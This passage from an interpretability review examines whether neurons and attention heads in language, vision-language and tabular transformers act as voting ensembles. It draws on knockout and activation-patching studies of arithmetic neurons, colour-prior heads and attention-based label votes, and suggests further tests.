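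Different periods also make different distinctions. Period 10 identifies the last digit but can't tell 14 from 24, while period 2 distinguishes only odd from even. When Feucht and colleagues removed the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The model's output was still roughly right, but the model had lost the distinction between odd and even. Removing these neurons was therefore more like removing a specific piece of information than removing one of many votes on the same question.

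These neurons meet one condition for a vote better than the "an" group does. They are all in layer 18, so none can use another's output as input, and the network adds their separate contributions. But they are not interchangeable, and Feucht and colleagues did not compare the neurons' errors.

The two accounts of arithmetic overlap. A neuron that favours results with a certain remainder implements a rule in Nikankin and colleagues' sense, and it may also be one of Feucht and colleagues' periodic neurons. But at least in layer 18, the rules fit together as a coordinated code for numbers and are less like a miscellaneous collection.

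Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, provide a hint about shared errors. They gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a set of neurons that matter in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model uses the same neurons in successful and failed runs, but with different activity.

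That would fit the whole group receiving poor information and failing together. However, the copied activity helps write the right answer directly, so it might correct the output whatever caused the failure. Recording which neurons favoured the wrong answer in each failed run would be a better test of whether their errors coincide.

### The usual colour of a blue strawberry

Knocking out attention heads is another way to test whether a large group shares a decision. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colours, such as a blue strawberry. The models had to report either the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. The researchers ran knockouts only on pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly.

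They first swapped individual heads' outputs between the two questions to find heads that moved the answer toward the question the output came from. They then set these heads to zero. In five models, removing the whole group changed 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed at most 7.5% of answers about the visible colour, so general damage does not explain the result. Two models differed sharply in how much a single head mattered:

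| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by removing the group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by removing the most important head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head could produce | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, most of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were removed did not change when any single one was. Removing single heads still lowered the right answer's margin, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Unlike a strict chain, a vote that adds scores would behave this way, because each loss reduces the margin but only several together change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

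However, the heads in a group do different jobs. Lietzow and colleagues found that a few late heads write a colour directly into the residual stream, while most of the others have strong effects without writing an answer. They call these others "routing heads" because these heads control which information later modules receive. In Qwen-VL 7B, for example, many heads in the group attend more to the words and less to the image when the question is about the usual colour.

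Knocking out a routing head can lower the margin by depriving a writing head of information. The margin losses from single heads are therefore not 21 separate votes, and some may count the same contribution twice. The dominant head in PaliGemma 3B is the earliest of its group, so it too may matter because later heads depend on it.

The Qwen-VL result is good evidence that, for most images, the decision doesn't depend on a single head. To support the claim that the heads vote, the researchers would need to separate the writing heads from the routing heads, remove the writing heads alone and in combination, and compare how much the margin falls each time. They would also need to know whether the writing heads favour the wrong colour on different images from one another.

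### Votes inferred from attention and weights

Two other studies describe voting more directly but offer weaker evidence that modules are the voters. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines transformers that make predictions from tables instead of text. Each model receives rows with known labels, such as customers who did or did not repay a loan, and predicts the label of a new row.

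For one such model, TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues propose that layer 9 takes a weighted vote. The score for label $c$ is

$$\sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \alpha_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of row $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the attention that the new row pays to it. Predictions from this formula had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own probabilities and were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the model. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention in layer 9 uniform, so that every row had the same weight, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, no better than always choosing the most common label.

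In this account, the voters are rows of the table, and their votes come from the people who compiled the data. The largest attention weight averaged 0.925 out of a possible 1, which suggests that one row's vote often outweighs all the others combined.

Biloš and colleagues also removed the six attention heads in layer 9 one at a time, on ten datasets. The average losses were 3.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 0 percentage points. They conclude that the vote is spread across the heads, with none dominant. These losses add up to 4.7 points, far less than the damage from uniform attention. The remaining heads may compensate for the missing one, or the heads' contributions may add together but removing one may not be enough to cross the threshold for a wrong answer. The heads may also attend to the same rows and repeat the same vote. Biloš and colleagues did not remove heads in combination. Doing so would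 be the first step toward distinguishing these possibilities.

Their formula describes how the model's outputs relate to its attention, and they state that such rules "are not claims about internal computation". Another model, TabICLv2, reaches similar accuracy but is better described by a different rule, which averages the representations of all rows with the same label and chooses the label whose average is nearest.

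*Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* bases its case for voting on a comparison of two tasks. In both, a two-layer transformer sees labelled points from two groups and must assign a new point to one of them. When the groups have different centres, some first-layer heads write strongly along the direction that decides the answer, with an alignment above 0.7. When the groups have the same centre but different spreads, the alignment in that layer stays below 0.26 and the decision appears only in the second layer. The paper infers that the model uses a voting ensemble for the first task and a step-by-step computation for the second.

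The contrast makes it less likely that first-layer heads align with the answer whatever the task. But the alignment comes from the network's weights, which determine where a head can write. It doesn't show what the head writes for a particular point, or whether removing the head would change the answer. The paper calls its evidence correlational and leaves causal tests to future work. In such a small network, a researcher could knock out the first-layer heads in every combination and record which points each head gets wrong.
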